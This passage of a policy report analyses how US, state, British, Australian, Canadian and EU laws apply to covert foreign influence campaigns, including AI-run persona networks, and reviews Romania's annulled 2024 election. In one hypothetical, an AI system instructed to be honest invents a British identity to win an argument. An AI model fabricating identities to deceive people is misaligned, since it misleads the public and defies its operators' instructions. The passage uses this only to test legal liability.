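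Firms have also continued to register voluntarily. Clock Tower X, for example, did so seven months after the memorandum. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *The Leniency Lobby* (2026) counted 3,002 filings describing foreign clients and contracts between January 2013 and May 2026, or roughly 220 a year. Firms that lobby openly still have reason to register, because they have reputations to protect and wilfully hiding a client remains a crime. Neither reason would matter much to someone covertly restoring suspended accounts at home.

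### The September 2026 warning

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department reminded citizens and foreigners in a press release that they could face civil and criminal penalties, under statutes that had not changed, for acting as undisclosed foreign agents. The release mentioned "intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" and other deception meant to influence public debate.

Covington's blog, Inside Political Law, called the release "unusual" and said it might signal stepped-up enforcement. The law firm Wiley made the same prediction in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, after describing criminal enforcement over the past year as relatively quiet. The wording would apply quite well to a persona network, which relies entirely on false affiliation.

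In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion, that the targets were ordinary opponents of data centres. Two days before the release, Trump had begun posting that opposition to AI was a treasonous conspiracy traceable to China. The release referred to public demonstrations and to people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power".

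Klippenstein overstates the law in saying that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government. The duty applies to agents, and a person who opposes a data centre because of the electricity bill is not an agent, even if the Chinese government welcomes the opposition. But a protester who reads the release may not know that, and fear of an investigation can deter people from protesting even if nobody is charged.

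Members of Congress had already asked for investigations. In June, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Department to look into foreign efforts to manipulate opinion on data centres, while accepting that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs. In July, Representative Lance Gooden (2026) asked it to investigate foreign-linked advocacy groups and nonprofits for violations of disclosure law, including FARA. Foreign money behind an American group is a legitimate subject for FARA, but an inquiry into American nonprofits would not reach the operators of the data-centre campaign that OpenAI documented, who were likely in China.

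A year earlier, in a memorandum on political violence dated 25 September 2025 (NSPM-7), the president had told the FBI-led terrorism task forces to investigate possible FARA violations by nongovernmental organisations and by Americans with close foreign ties. Within eight months, the administration had restricted FARA charges, treating them as a form of "weaponization", and then recommended using FARA against groups it suspected of supporting domestic terrorism.

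### The powers FARA lacks

FARA enforcement was rare long before Bondi's memorandum. FARA.us counts only ten criminal cases from 1988 to 2018. A 2016 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general criticised lax enforcement and recorded complaints from FBI agents that they could not get approval to bring charges, as Covington's *FARA* (2026) recounts. Some of that was reluctance, and some of it was the statute. When the Department suspects that a firm should have registered, the usual sequence is as follows:

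1. The FARA Unit writes to the firm and asks about its work. The firm can decline to answer, because FARA gives the unit no power to demand documents at this stage.
2. If the unit has enough evidence from other sources, it sends a letter stating that the firm must register.
3. If the firm refuses, the Department can sue for a court order. The order can compel registration, but the Act provides no civil fine for the months or years of silence.
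4. Alternatively, prosecutors can open a criminal investigation, in which a grand jury can demand documents. To convict, they must prove that the violation was wilful.

Rather perversely, officials may inspect the books of a firm that has registered but not those of a firm they suspect of avoiding registration.

The Department does not always take the third step. It sent a letter telling AJ+, an online affiliate of the Qatari-funded broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within thirty days. AJ+ did not register, and the Department chose not to use its power to sue. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* describes this as apparently the only such letter to end that way.

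Even a lawsuit can come too late to make an agent register. In 2022 the Department sued the casino developer Steve Wynn, alleging that he had lobbied Trump for China in 2017. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the civil duty to register ends when the work for the foreign principal ends, so a court could not order Wynn to register. This is a serious weakness against AI-run campaigns, many of which last only weeks, because an agent could finish the job and close the accounts before the unit had sent its first letter. The agent could still be criminally liable, but the February 2025 memorandum discourages criminal charges for this kind of conduct.

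The memorandum's instruction to rely on civil enforcement, the part of FARA with the fewest powers, does more damage than its wording suggests. Before the memorandum, the threat of prosecution had made up for some of the gaps. Barry Bennett, a registered lobbyist for Qatar, set up an unregistered front company that ran a $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia, partly through social media. In 2024 he paid $100,000 under an agreement to avoid prosecution. Without a credible criminal charge, the Department would have had no obvious way to get that money.

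Congress could fill these gaps without rewriting the whole Act. A 2021 Senate bill, the Foreign Agents Disclosure and Registration Enhancement Act, would have let the Department demand documents in civil investigations, as it already can in antitrust cases. For an AI-run campaign, the useful documents would be contracts, payment records and the instructions given to the AI system. A demand could also reveal smaller details, such as the names of the influencers whom Bridges Partners paid on Israel's behalf.

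Civil fines would need careful design because AI makes the number of messages a poor measure of how serious a violation is. If a firm sent three million AI-written texts without the required label, a fine of $100 per text would total $300 million, which a court would be unlikely to approve, while a flat fine of $5,000 would be a trivial business expense. A fine tied to the value of the foreign contract would make more sense. It would also reach firms that were careless rather than wilful, probably the more common case.

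The bills that have advanced furthest are more modest. Inside Political Law reports that in late 2025 the Senate passed two bills to broaden what lobbyists disclose about foreign involvement, including the Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act. Both bills concern lobbying reports and would do little about persona networks.

The case against stronger powers is that FARA is so broad that even a request from a private person or charity abroad can bring a group under it. A power to demand documents would therefore let officials investigate an environmental group over an email from a partner in Germany. Even if the group never had to register, it would have to hire lawyers and either hand over its correspondence or go to court. NSPM-7 and the letters about data centres give reasons to take this risk seriously, and a future administration of the other party could pick different targets.

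The objection strongly supports narrowing the powers but only weakly supports leaving FARA as it is. Congress could allow demands only with specific evidence of work for a foreign government or party, require a judge's approval, and exclude membership and donor lists unrelated to that work. Those limits would exclude most of the German emails but still allow cases like Bennett's. They would not prevent selective enforcement, because officials would still decide whom to suspect.

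None of these reforms would help against a campaign run entirely from abroad. The useful federal powers there are still seizures, sanctions, and warnings of the kind the closed offices used to give. The memorandum's limit on FARA and Section 951 charges does not affect seizures or sanctions.

### State laws and the federal challenge to them

Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma passed their own registration laws in 2025, and Inside Political Law reports activity in at least five more states in early 2026. These laws typically cover work for "countries of concern" such as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. A law of that kind would not apply to Clock Tower X's work for Israel.

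Nebraska's version covers agents of foreign adversaries and terrorist organisations. The state runs a public search portal, and the Nebraska Attorney General's *FATARA Semi-Annual Report* (2026) lists registered agents by country or organisation, with their activities, money and informational materials. These disclosures might expose a local lobbyist whom federal officials had overlooked. But a state attorney general is no better equipped than the FBI to find an operator in Beijing, and has much less intelligence to work from.

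These state laws also face constitutional objections that FARA does not. Foreign relations are mainly a federal responsibility, and a firm could argue that a state has no authority to keep its own list of hostile countries. The Eleventh Circuit upheld Section 951 partly because it covers agents of every foreign government, and a state defending a law aimed at six countries cannot use that argument. States would probably reply that the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, which was directed at foreign adversaries, but Congress passed that law, so the case did not test a state's authority over foreign relations.

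State laws on bots and deepfakes face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department created it the following month. The order's supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden AI companies and slow development. That objection is reasonable for conflicting technical standards, but less persuasive against a rule that a bot must identify itself to voters, because an honest operator can comply by adding one sentence.

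The order does not repeal any state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with a federal statute, interferes unlawfully with interstate commerce or violates the Constitution in some other way. Congress has passed no general AI statute for a bot law to conflict with, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The commerce argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork from pigs raised in other states. First Amendment challenges are more promising, as the rulings against state deepfake laws have shown, and private plaintiffs such as X were already bringing them before the task force existed.

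## Britain's registration scheme, with Australia and Canada compared

British law has two advantages over FARA. It covers posts sent from abroad to a British audience, and officials can demand information from people they suspect of failing to register. The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS), part of the National Security Act 2023, came into force on 1 July 2025. The same Act created an offence of foreign interference, which carries up to 14 years in prison and can apply to anyone who uses a false identity on behalf of a foreign state. As written, the scheme and the offence cover most of the campaigns that fall outside American law, but eight months after FIRS began, its public register had only 11 entries.

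### The political influence tier

FIRS has two tiers. The political influence tier covers work for any foreign state except Ireland. According to the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), a person or company must register an arrangement that meets four conditions:

1. It is with a foreign power, which means a head of state, a government, a public agency, a regional authority or a ruling party. The arrangement can be a contract or an informal exchange of favours.
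2. It involves a direction from that foreign power.
3. The direction is to carry out political influence activities in the UK, or to arrange for someone else to do so.
4. No exemption applies.

A Chinese province or police force is a foreign power under this definition, so the likely clients of the data-centre campaign would qualify. A private foreign company is not a foreign power, although it would be a foreign principal under FARA. The invented European financier presented as Tenet Media's backer would have been a much better cover story in Britain, where a contract with a private financier does not have to be registered.

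A direction is an order or instruction that the recipient is formally or informally obliged to follow. A request can also be a direction if it comes with a reward, a threat or other pressure, and paying someone's travel expenses is enough. In one of the guidance's examples, a consultant has to register because a diplomat asks them to press for visa-free travel and offers an expenses-paid trip to a conference. By the same reasoning, the free trips to Russia that Ionov provided could have turned some of his requests to the Uhuru movement into directions. An unrewarded favour for a foreign official with no hold over the person would not count, nor would a grant with no conditions.

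To meet the third condition, the activity must be a public communication (including a social media post), a message to a minister, MP or other senior figure, or the distribution of money, goods or services in the UK. It must also aim to influence an election or referendum, a decision by ministers or a government department, a political party's proceedings, or a member of one of the UK's legislatures. The guidance excludes attempts to influence a local council's decision, so a campaign to stop a council from approving a data centre might fall outside the scheme unless it also aimed to influence national policy.

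Private conversations with voters are a more serious gap. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a person makes a public communication by publishing or disseminating information, or by producing it for that purpose. Sending one message to 10,000 people probably qualifies, but it is much less clear that holding 10,000 different conversations, which GoLaxy claimed it could provide, would also qualify.

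The agent has 28 days from the day of the arrangement to register, and may start work before doing so. That is a long time for an AI-run campaign. A general election takes place only about five weeks after Parliament is dissolved, so an agency hired at dissolution could lawfully wait until the last week to register. The Home Office then reviews each entry before publishing it. FARA is stricter on both points.

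### A label instead of a registration

A public communication does not count as a political influence activity if it is "reasonably clear" from the communication itself that a foreign power is behind it. A lobbying firm that publishes articles for a foreign ministry must register if it hides the connection, but not if each article states it. This rule puts the disclosure where readers can see it and gives firms a good reason to label their work.

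It also means the public may learn less about the work than under FARA, which requires both a label and a filing. Clock Tower X's websites named Israel in the footer. If a British court decided that this made the source reasonably clear, a similar firm in London would not have to register its websites. The public would then not see the contract, the price or the clause about influencing chatbot answers. The firm would still have to register any direct lobbying of ministers.

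The guidance does not specify how prominent the label must be, or what happens when a chatbot repeats the article without it. The statutory test is whether the source is clear "from the communication", which suggests that a firm could not rely on a statement elsewhere on its website and that a text message would need its own label.

A separate exemption means that a recognised news publisher does not have to register under the political influence tier, even if a foreign government directs it to publish an article criticising British policy. To qualify, a publisher must have, among other things, more than one contributor, editorial control, a complaints procedure, a published address and a standards code, which it may write itself. The exemption protects press freedom but also gives a foreign government a lawful way to place unlabelled opinion in a real newspaper. A website whose articles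 all come from one operator's AI system should not qualify, because the law requires the material to be "created by different persons".

### What officials can demand

The Home Secretary can send an information notice to anyone reasonably believed to be involved in an unregistered arrangement. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime. A notice could require a British agency to hand over its contract, its payment records and the instructions it gave to an AI system.

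The Home Secretary can use the power without a judge's approval, and so could use it to harass critics of the government. The scheme's narrow scope limits that risk. An environmental group that gets an email from a private partner in Germany has no arrangement with a foreign power, so the Home Secretary would have no basis for a notice. The Act also protects legally privileged material, confidential journalistic material and journalists' sources. It forbids sending a notice to a foreign power, so the Home Secretary cannot use one to question the ministry that ordered a campaign.

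Failing to register under the political influence tier carries up to two years in prison, but only if the person knew the scheme covered the arrangement. Anyone who does the work faces a stricter test and commits an offence if, given what they knew, they ought reasonably to have known that they were acting under an unregistered arrangement.

### The enhanced tier for Russia and Iran

The enhanced tier is for states and state-controlled organisations that ministers consider a particular risk. It currently covers Russia and Iran, according to the government's page *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025). Anyone who acts in the UK at their direction must register, whether or not the activity is political. Running an AI persona that befriends people in Birmingham at Russia's direction therefore falls within this tier, even if the persona has not mentioned politics. This avoids most of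 the arguments about local councils and private chats.

The deadlines and penalties are stricter too. *What is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), an official factsheet, says that registration is due within ten days and before any work begins, and that the maximum sentence is five years. Recognised news publishers have no specific exemption here. The public register generally leaves out enhanced-tier arrangements unless they involve political influence.

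China is the obvious omission from the list, though in March 2026 the government was considering adding certain Chinese state-owned entities, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Listing could matter a good deal for contractors like GoLaxy, which was founded by a state research institute, because a listed organisation has to register its own activities in the UK. Unless ministers list it, a Chinese contractor has to register only when it has an arrangement that the political influence tier covers.

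### Three AI campaigns under the scheme

Suppose a foreign ministry, neither Russian nor Iranian, wants Parliament to reject an arms deal, and its own civil servants use AI to run 200 accounts from their capital. If the accounts carry the ministry's name, nobody has to register, because the scheme exempts foreign powers and their staff. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024) observed that an open Russian embassy campaign on social media during local elections would likewise not be unlawful. No law forbids such campaigns, although custom between states discourages them.

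The position changes if one of the accounts claims to belong to a nurse in Leeds. Section 72 of the Act forbids a foreign power's staff to carry out political influence activities while misrepresenting what they are doing or the capacity in which they act, unless the foreign power has registered the activities. A misrepresentation is a statement, other conduct or an omission that a reasonable person would consider false or misleading in a material way, and it can consist of true information presented misleadingly. The false nurse's account clearly qualifies. An anonymous account that says nothing about its owner might also qualify, because omissions count.

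The civil servants commit an offence if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that they are making a misrepresentation. That standard is useful when an AI system conducts the conversations. Suppose the civil servants told the system to be honest, but it invented a childhood in Leeds to win an argument. No court has decided whether the civil servants "made" that statement. But if they were reading the conversations, they could hardly claim they had no reason to know about it.

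The civil servants would not be exempt just because they never left their office. The guidance treats material posted on a foreign website as activity in the UK if it is clearly aimed at a British audience. But British police could not arrest the civil servants unless they travelled somewhere that would hand them over.

In a second version of the campaign, a state-owned company runs the accounts. The scheme does not treat a company as a foreign power merely because a government owns it. The company must register if the ministry instructs it to oppose the arms deal, because it is then the ministry's agent, but not if it runs the campaign for its own commercial reasons.

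A British subcontractor's liability also depends on whether the company is acting on its own account or on the ministry's orders. If the company is acting on its own account, a man in Manchester whom it pays to keep fifty phones online has nothing to register. If the ministry gave the order and the company failed to register it, he commits an offence by helping after the deadline, provided he knew or ought to have known about the arrangement. But under the guidance, subcontractors have no specific duty to investigate who is directing the work. Knowing that the state owns the company is not enough by itself. A ministry can therefore protect everyone further down the chain from liability by giving its orders orally and only to the company's directors.

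In the third version, the ministry hires a London agency, the kind of case the scheme handles best. The contract counts as a direction, the agency has an address, and an information notice can be used to obtain its files. The agency can comply by labelling every post or by registering. To register, it must describe the activities, their purpose and the people or entities who will carry them out. The guidance does not mention AI in its list of what every registrant must provide, so an agency could describe 200 personas simply as a social media campaign, although it would risk a charge of giving misleading information.

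An honest registration would satisfy FIRS, but it would not make it lawful to use the false nurse. The agency would have told the Home Office in writing about conduct that may be a different and much more serious crime.

### The foreign interference offence

Section 13 of the *National Security Act 2023* does not depend on registration. Prosecutors must prove three things:

- The person engaged in prohibited conduct, which means a crime, coercion or a misrepresentation.
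- The conduct had the required connection with a foreign power.
- The person intended the conduct to have an "interference effect", or was reckless about whether it would.

Interference effects include interfering with how someone takes part in an election or makes a political decision, and prejudicing the UK's safety or interests. The list expressly covers local councils, so the campaign against a data centre could fall under this offence even if FIRS does not cover it. The offence can also cover a private chat, because the misrepresentation does not have to be public.

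The Act gives lying about one's identity or purpose as an example of misrepresentation, so the message itself can be accurate. If the operators of the data-centre campaign had posed as Britons to influence a British election, their false identities could have been enough. But the falsehood has to be material to the interference effect, so someone who lies about their age while arguing about politics is unlikely to commit this offence.

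The mental element is harder to prove than under FIRS. The person must know or intend that the representation is false or misleading, whereas section 72 also covers people who ought to have known. An operator who tells an AI system to pose as British voters clearly intends the deception, but one who only tells it to "be persuasive" has a better defence if the system invents identities by itself. Section 15's definition of misrepresentation also leaves out the word "omission", so the case is weaker against an anonymous account that says nothing about who runs it.

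Section 31 of the Act does not require a foreign power to have directed the conduct. It is enough that a foreign power financed or otherwise assisted the conduct, or collaborated in it, including through intermediaries, if the person knew or ought to have known this. The condition can also apply to someone who only intends to benefit a foreign power. A volunteer who runs fake accounts to help the Russian government could therefore be guilty without ever having spoken to a Russian official, though neither FARA nor Section 951 would cover that volunteer.

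Subsection (3) can cover operations in which different people write the posts, maintain the accounts and pay the bills. It applies to someone who takes part in a course of conduct intending to cause interference, and who intends or believes that another participant will do the prohibited part. An editor who never used a false account could be guilty if they knew how colleagues would use the text. Because the subsection refers to another "person", it would not apply if the only other participant were an AI system. Prosecutors would then have to treat the misrepresentation as the operator's own.

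The American offences each missed the Talarico video for a different reason, but British law goes much further on paper. If Storm-1516 released a similar video about a parliamentary candidate, the false accuser would be a misrepresentation of identity, and damaging the candidate before polling day would be strong evidence of intent to influence voters. The offence applies to conduct anywhere in the world and has no minimum spending requirement. Section 106 of the older Representation of the People Act 1983 also prohibits false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. The main obstacle in Britain would be finding and arresting the person who made the video.

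The offence is broad, and "prejudicing the interests of the United Kingdom" is a vague phrase. A campaign group that takes a foreign government grant and publishes a misleading graph might worry that the offence covers it. Honest mistakes are not covered, because the person must know or intend the graph to be misleading. Prosecutors also need the Attorney General's consent, although the Attorney General belongs to the government that the group may be criticising.

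Few cases have tested these laws. In May 2024 prosecutors charged three men with foreign interference and with assisting Hong Kong's intelligence service. The interference charge concerned an alleged forced entry into a home, so it had little in common with a network of fake online personas.

Parliament has since added a power aimed at organisations. Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* explains that the Home Secretary can designate a body if she reasonably believes it has been involved in foreign interference or other hostile activity for a foreign power, and considers designation necessary to protect the UK. According to the government's factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), it becomes a crime to support, assist or obtain material benefits from a designated body. This could make prosecution simpler in a case like that of the man with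 fifty phones. If his employer were a designated contractor, prosecutors could show that he had helped the contractor instead of proving that a ministry had ordered the campaign.

### The duty on platforms

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes foreign interference a "priority" offence, alongside crimes such as terrorism and fraud. Social media companies must assess the risk that people will use their services to commit it. They must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to the offence, and remove such content swiftly once they know about it. These duties took effect in March 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

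A platform must treat a post as illegal, even without a conviction, if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including intention. If an automated account made the post, then under the Act the platform must consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the software. This deals with the problem that an AI system has no intentions a court would recognise.

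The foreign connection is harder to infer. A platform can see that 200 accounts share a device or post at the same times, but that pattern could equally come from a British marketing firm. An attribution by Graphika or a government agency might give the platform grounds to infer a foreign connection. Without one, the platform can remove the accounts for breaking its own rules on fake identities, which is how X dealt with Meliorator. The British duty mainly gives platforms a reason to look for such networks and lets a regulator ask what they did about them.

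Chatbots fall partly within the Act. Ofcom said in 2024 that an AI tool that searches several websites can count as a search service, and search services have their own duty to minimise the risk that users encounter priority illegal content. If a chatbot repeated a Storm-1516 accusation from the web, Ofcom could therefore ask whether the company behind it had met this duty. The company could reply that the answer was not itself an offence because the company did not intend to deceive anyone for Russia.

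Ofcom's early enforcement under the Act concentrated on child sexual abuse material, age checks on pornography sites and a suicide forum. These priorities are understandable, and the content involved is easier to identify than a fake nurse's account run by a foreign state. But these cases give platforms little guidance on how much work Ofcom expects them to do on foreign interference.

### Eleven public registrations

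The public register had 11 entries by 5 March 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*. That count excludes most enhanced-tier registrations and any others the Home Office withholds for reasons such as safety. The labelling exception also means that some open campaigns do not have to register. Even so, 11 is few for a country with a large lobbying industry, and far fewer than the number of new registrations under FARA each year.

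*Follow-up on FIRS Data Publication*, a letter from a Home Office minister (Hanson, 2026), promised fuller figures in the scheme's first annual report, with the numbers of registrations, information notices, charges and convictions. The report was due as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026, but the government does not appear to have published it by early December.

Ministers have disclosed little in the meantime. Asked in April how many breaches had led to prosecutions, the security minister Dan Jarvis gave no number and referred to the coming report (Jarvis (2026), in *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*). In June, he told Parliament that the government referred cases to the police where it believed someone had committed an offence, but this did not indicate how many cases the police had received.

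In another answer, Jarvis said the scheme enables transparency and "early disruption" but "does not regulate the activity of foreign actors". The second remark understates the Act's reach, since section 72 forbids foreign officials to deceive the British public about who they are. But it fairly describes how the scheme is likely to work in practice, because nearly everyone who registers will be a person or firm in Britain.

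### The Rycroft Review and the elections bill

In November 2025 a court jailed Nathan Gill, a former leader of Reform UK in Wales, for taking bribes to make pro-Russian statements while he was a member of the European Parliament. The government then asked Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, to review the rules. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government published *The Rycroft Review* (2026) on 25 March. Its full title describes its subject as foreign "financial influence and interference", which fits bribery better than AI personas.

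Money is also prominent in the legislation that followed. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records a new clause, debated in the House of Commons in September, that would treat any cryptocurrency donation to a political party as coming from a person who is not allowed to donate, so the party would have to return it or hand it over. This would close a plausible route for hidden foreign money, but a persona network can support a party without giving it anything.

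The bill was still before the House of Lords in late November. *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reported that the Electoral Commission wanted Parliament to strengthen it. Britain has long banned political advertising on television and radio. A proposed change to the bill, UK Parliament's *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*, would extend the ban to online video and audio services such as YouTube, and Ofcom would enforce it. The Lords had not yet considered the amendment.

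Such a ban would stop a foreign state from buying advertising slots before videos, as long as the service recognised the advertisement as political. It would do little about unpaid posts from false accounts. Britain's existing labelling rule also leaves most of these out. Since 2023, paid online political advertisements have had to name the people responsible for them, but unpaid posts need this "imprint" only if they come from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners, so the rule does not cover posts from the invented nurse in Leeds.

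Ministers have also rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians because, they said, there is no reliable way to tell whether AI made something (Mortimer 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, 1 December). That is a good argument against making platforms detect and delete every deepfake automatically, because they would delete some genuine videos too. It is less convincing against an offence that applies only to the maker, because prosecutors can often prove a fake without detection software, for example from the maker's files or from evidence that the person shown was somewhere else.

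A ban on deepfakes would add less against foreign operations than it seems to, because using a deepfake to deceive British voters for a foreign power can already be foreign interference, whether the fake was made with AI or an actor. Existing law leaves a larger gap for deepfakes by domestic campaigners who aren't acting for a foreign power.

### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada require the agents of a wider range of foreign principals to register than Britain does. Both include companies that a foreign government controls, so a consultant who lobbies for a state-owned railway manufacturer may have to register in Australia or Canada but not in Britain.

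| | Britain (political influence tier) | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation | Since July 2025 | Since December 2018 | Since August 2026 |
| Whose agents register | Those of governments, public bodies and ruling parties | Those of governments, political organisations, and companies and individuals tied to a government | Those of foreign states and the entities they control |
| Link required | Direction | An arrangement, service, order, request or direction | Direction or association |
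| Deadline | 28 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Online posts | Covered, unless the source is reasonably clear | Covered, and must carry a disclosure | Covered, including social media |
| Results | 11 public entries by March 2026 | A 2024 parliamentary review called for major reform | Too early to judge |

Australia's scheme is the oldest of the three and the closest to FARA. The Australian Department of Finance's *Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme regulatory functions* describes the scheme as regulating people who act for foreign principals "for the purpose of political or governmental influence". It covers lobbying, communications and payments. An agent who publishes something for a foreign principal must both register and identify the principal in the material, whereas in Britain a label can replace the filing. A request from the principal can be enough to create the duty to register.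 But both the agent and the principal must have known or expected that the agent would or might do registrable work, so an activist deceived about the origin of an AI persona would probably not have to register.

The results have disappointed many of the scheme's supporters. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister whose government introduced it, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that the register showed no organisation linked to the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party's main body for influence abroad, which he said could not be true. Kevin Rudd, another former prime minister, had registered under protest, partly because he had given interviews to foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC. The register therefore mainly records who is careful about the law.

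Australia has had more success with its criminal law. In 2023 a jury convicted Di Sanh Duong, a community leader in Melbourne, of preparing an act of foreign interference by cultivating a government minister for the benefit of the Chinese Communist Party. The case relied on conventional evidence, including intercepted phone calls, and did not involve the transparency register. The government still publishes figures on the register, most recently in the Attorney-General's Department's *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Operation of the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme*, released in February 2026.

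Canada's Parliament passed its law in June 2024, after a public inquiry had begun examining Chinese and other interference in Canadian elections. The government took another two years to write the detailed rules, published in the Canada Gazette as the *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (2026). The registry opened on 4 August 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance*, people with existing arrangements had until 3 October to register, and anyone who makes a new arrangement must register it within 14 days.

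The Canadian Act expressly covers spreading information about a political or governmental process through social media. It also applies to people who act "in association with" a foreign principal, which may be easier to prove than direction. If a Canadian influencer and a foreign embassy planned AI-generated videos together as equals, a Canadian court could find an association even where a British court might find no direction. The phrase is vague enough to worry people who merely cooperate with foreign institutions. According to the government's page, a published or streamed media interview with a foreign principal may need registering, so Canada could have its own version of the Rudd problem.

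Canada's scheme does not cover arrangements between governments acting within their official mandates. Canada therefore has the same difficulty as Britain with a campaign that a ministry runs through its own staff, and must rely on its separate criminal offences for foreign interference.

Australia's register is part of the Attorney-General's portfolio and Britain's belongs to the Home Office, but Canada's is run by an independent commission that can impose large fines, according to Global News' *Canada's foreign influence registry is now active. Here's how it works* (2026). The commission's head is Anton Boegman, the country's first foreign influence transparency commissioner (Carolino, 2026, *Federal government launches foreign influence public registry*). A minister who wanted to investigate critics would have to persuade someone outside the government, though this cannot prevent every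 political misuse of the law. Civil fines also let the commission punish a careless firm without a criminal trial.

Three days after the October deadline, Boegman told MPs that it was too early to tell whether people were complying. Bronskill (2026), in *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows*, reported that the office had so far focused on contacting people and organisations who might need to register. That approach should bring in consultants and community groups who did not know about the law. The office will have to use other means to find an operator who runs 200 fake Canadian personas and is knowingly avoiding registration.

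## The European Union: Romania's annulled election and duties on platforms

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election because of how the leading candidate had campaigned online. The runoff was two days away, and Romanians abroad were already voting in it. The European Union's main law against such campaigns, the Digital Services Act, makes large platforms reduce the risk of manipulation whoever is behind it, so regulators don't have to find a foreign agent first. But enforcement has been slow. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case against TikTok eleven days after the annulment and had still not decided it in October 2026.

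### The campaign for Călin Georgescu

Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first of 13 candidates on 24 November 2024, with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had been almost unknown a few weeks earlier, according to *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. He campaigned largely on TikTok and reported spending nothing.

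On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the Interior Ministry and three intelligence and communications services (Dobrescu, 2025). They described an influencer campaign and a large network of accounts that became active shortly before the vote. As many as 25,000 TikTok bots may have promoted Georgescu, according to Charter 97's *Romania's Constitutional Court Annuls Presidential Election Results* (2024). The files also alleged payments of $381,000 to TikTok influencers (ABC News, *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*). OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024) puts undeclared promotion on the platform at more than €1 million.

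On 2 December the Court had declined to annul the result. Two days after the notes came out, it reopened the case on its own initiative and ordered a rerun of the whole election. According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), it found that Georgescu had used digital technologies covertly and in breach of the election code, "as well as artificial intelligence". It also objected to the hidden funding and said the campaign had denied other candidates equal opportunities.

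### How much evidence the authorities published

There was almost no evidence about AI. The ruling did not identify any AI-made videos or explain how AI had helped Georgescu. The judges may have meant automated accounts or TikTok's recommendation system, which distributes every candidate's videos. Romania's election is often cited as a warning about AI, but the published record mostly describes paid influencers and coordinated accounts, neither of which requires AI.

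There was more evidence of Russian involvement, but it was indirect. The Associated Press's *Romania's top court annuls first round of presidential vote* reported that the files alleged a sprawling Russian campaign on TikTok, Telegram and other platforms. The notes themselves relied heavily on similarities to known Russian activity. One compared the influencer campaign to an earlier Russian one in Ukraine, and another described Russia's general aims and methods. They contained nothing like Ionov's messages to the Uhuru movement or the meeting notes from Doppelganger. PISM calls the case proof that Russia is able and willing to interfere in Western democracies, although it says only that Russia "possibly" supported Georgescu's campaign.

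Later findings complicated the picture:

- In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. Influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then supplied Georgescu's name. The party acknowledged hiring the agency but denied meaning to help Georgescu.
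- In March 2025 prosecutors detained a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, on suspicion of bribing voters through payments to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.
- TikTok reported in April 2025 that during 2024 it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians, according to Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*. It had also removed more than 5,500 election-related items since late October.
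- In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to cause violent unrest after the annulment, which Georgescu denies. The prosecutor general also described a long Russian information campaign in Romania, but the charges did not concern who ran the TikTok accounts.
- In February 2026 Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee published a report saying TikTok had told the Commission that it had found no evidence of the alleged 25,000-account network.

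The committee is hostile to European platform regulation, and TikTok has an interest in denying that it missed such a network. Even so, two years after the vote, the public evidence shows only that somebody secretly paid to promote Georgescu and that there was coordinated manipulation on TikTok. It does not establish how much of it Russia directed.

### Whether annulment was proportionate

Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning" and unprecedented in European constitutional history. The annulment punished some 9 million voters for the conduct of one campaign. The Court acted two days after the notes became public, which gave the other side no real chance to answer the evidence.

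In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out general principles for annulling elections. It said courts should do so only in exceptional circumstances, where violations may have affected the result, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders cannot check it. It also said the effect of an online campaign is particularly hard to prove.

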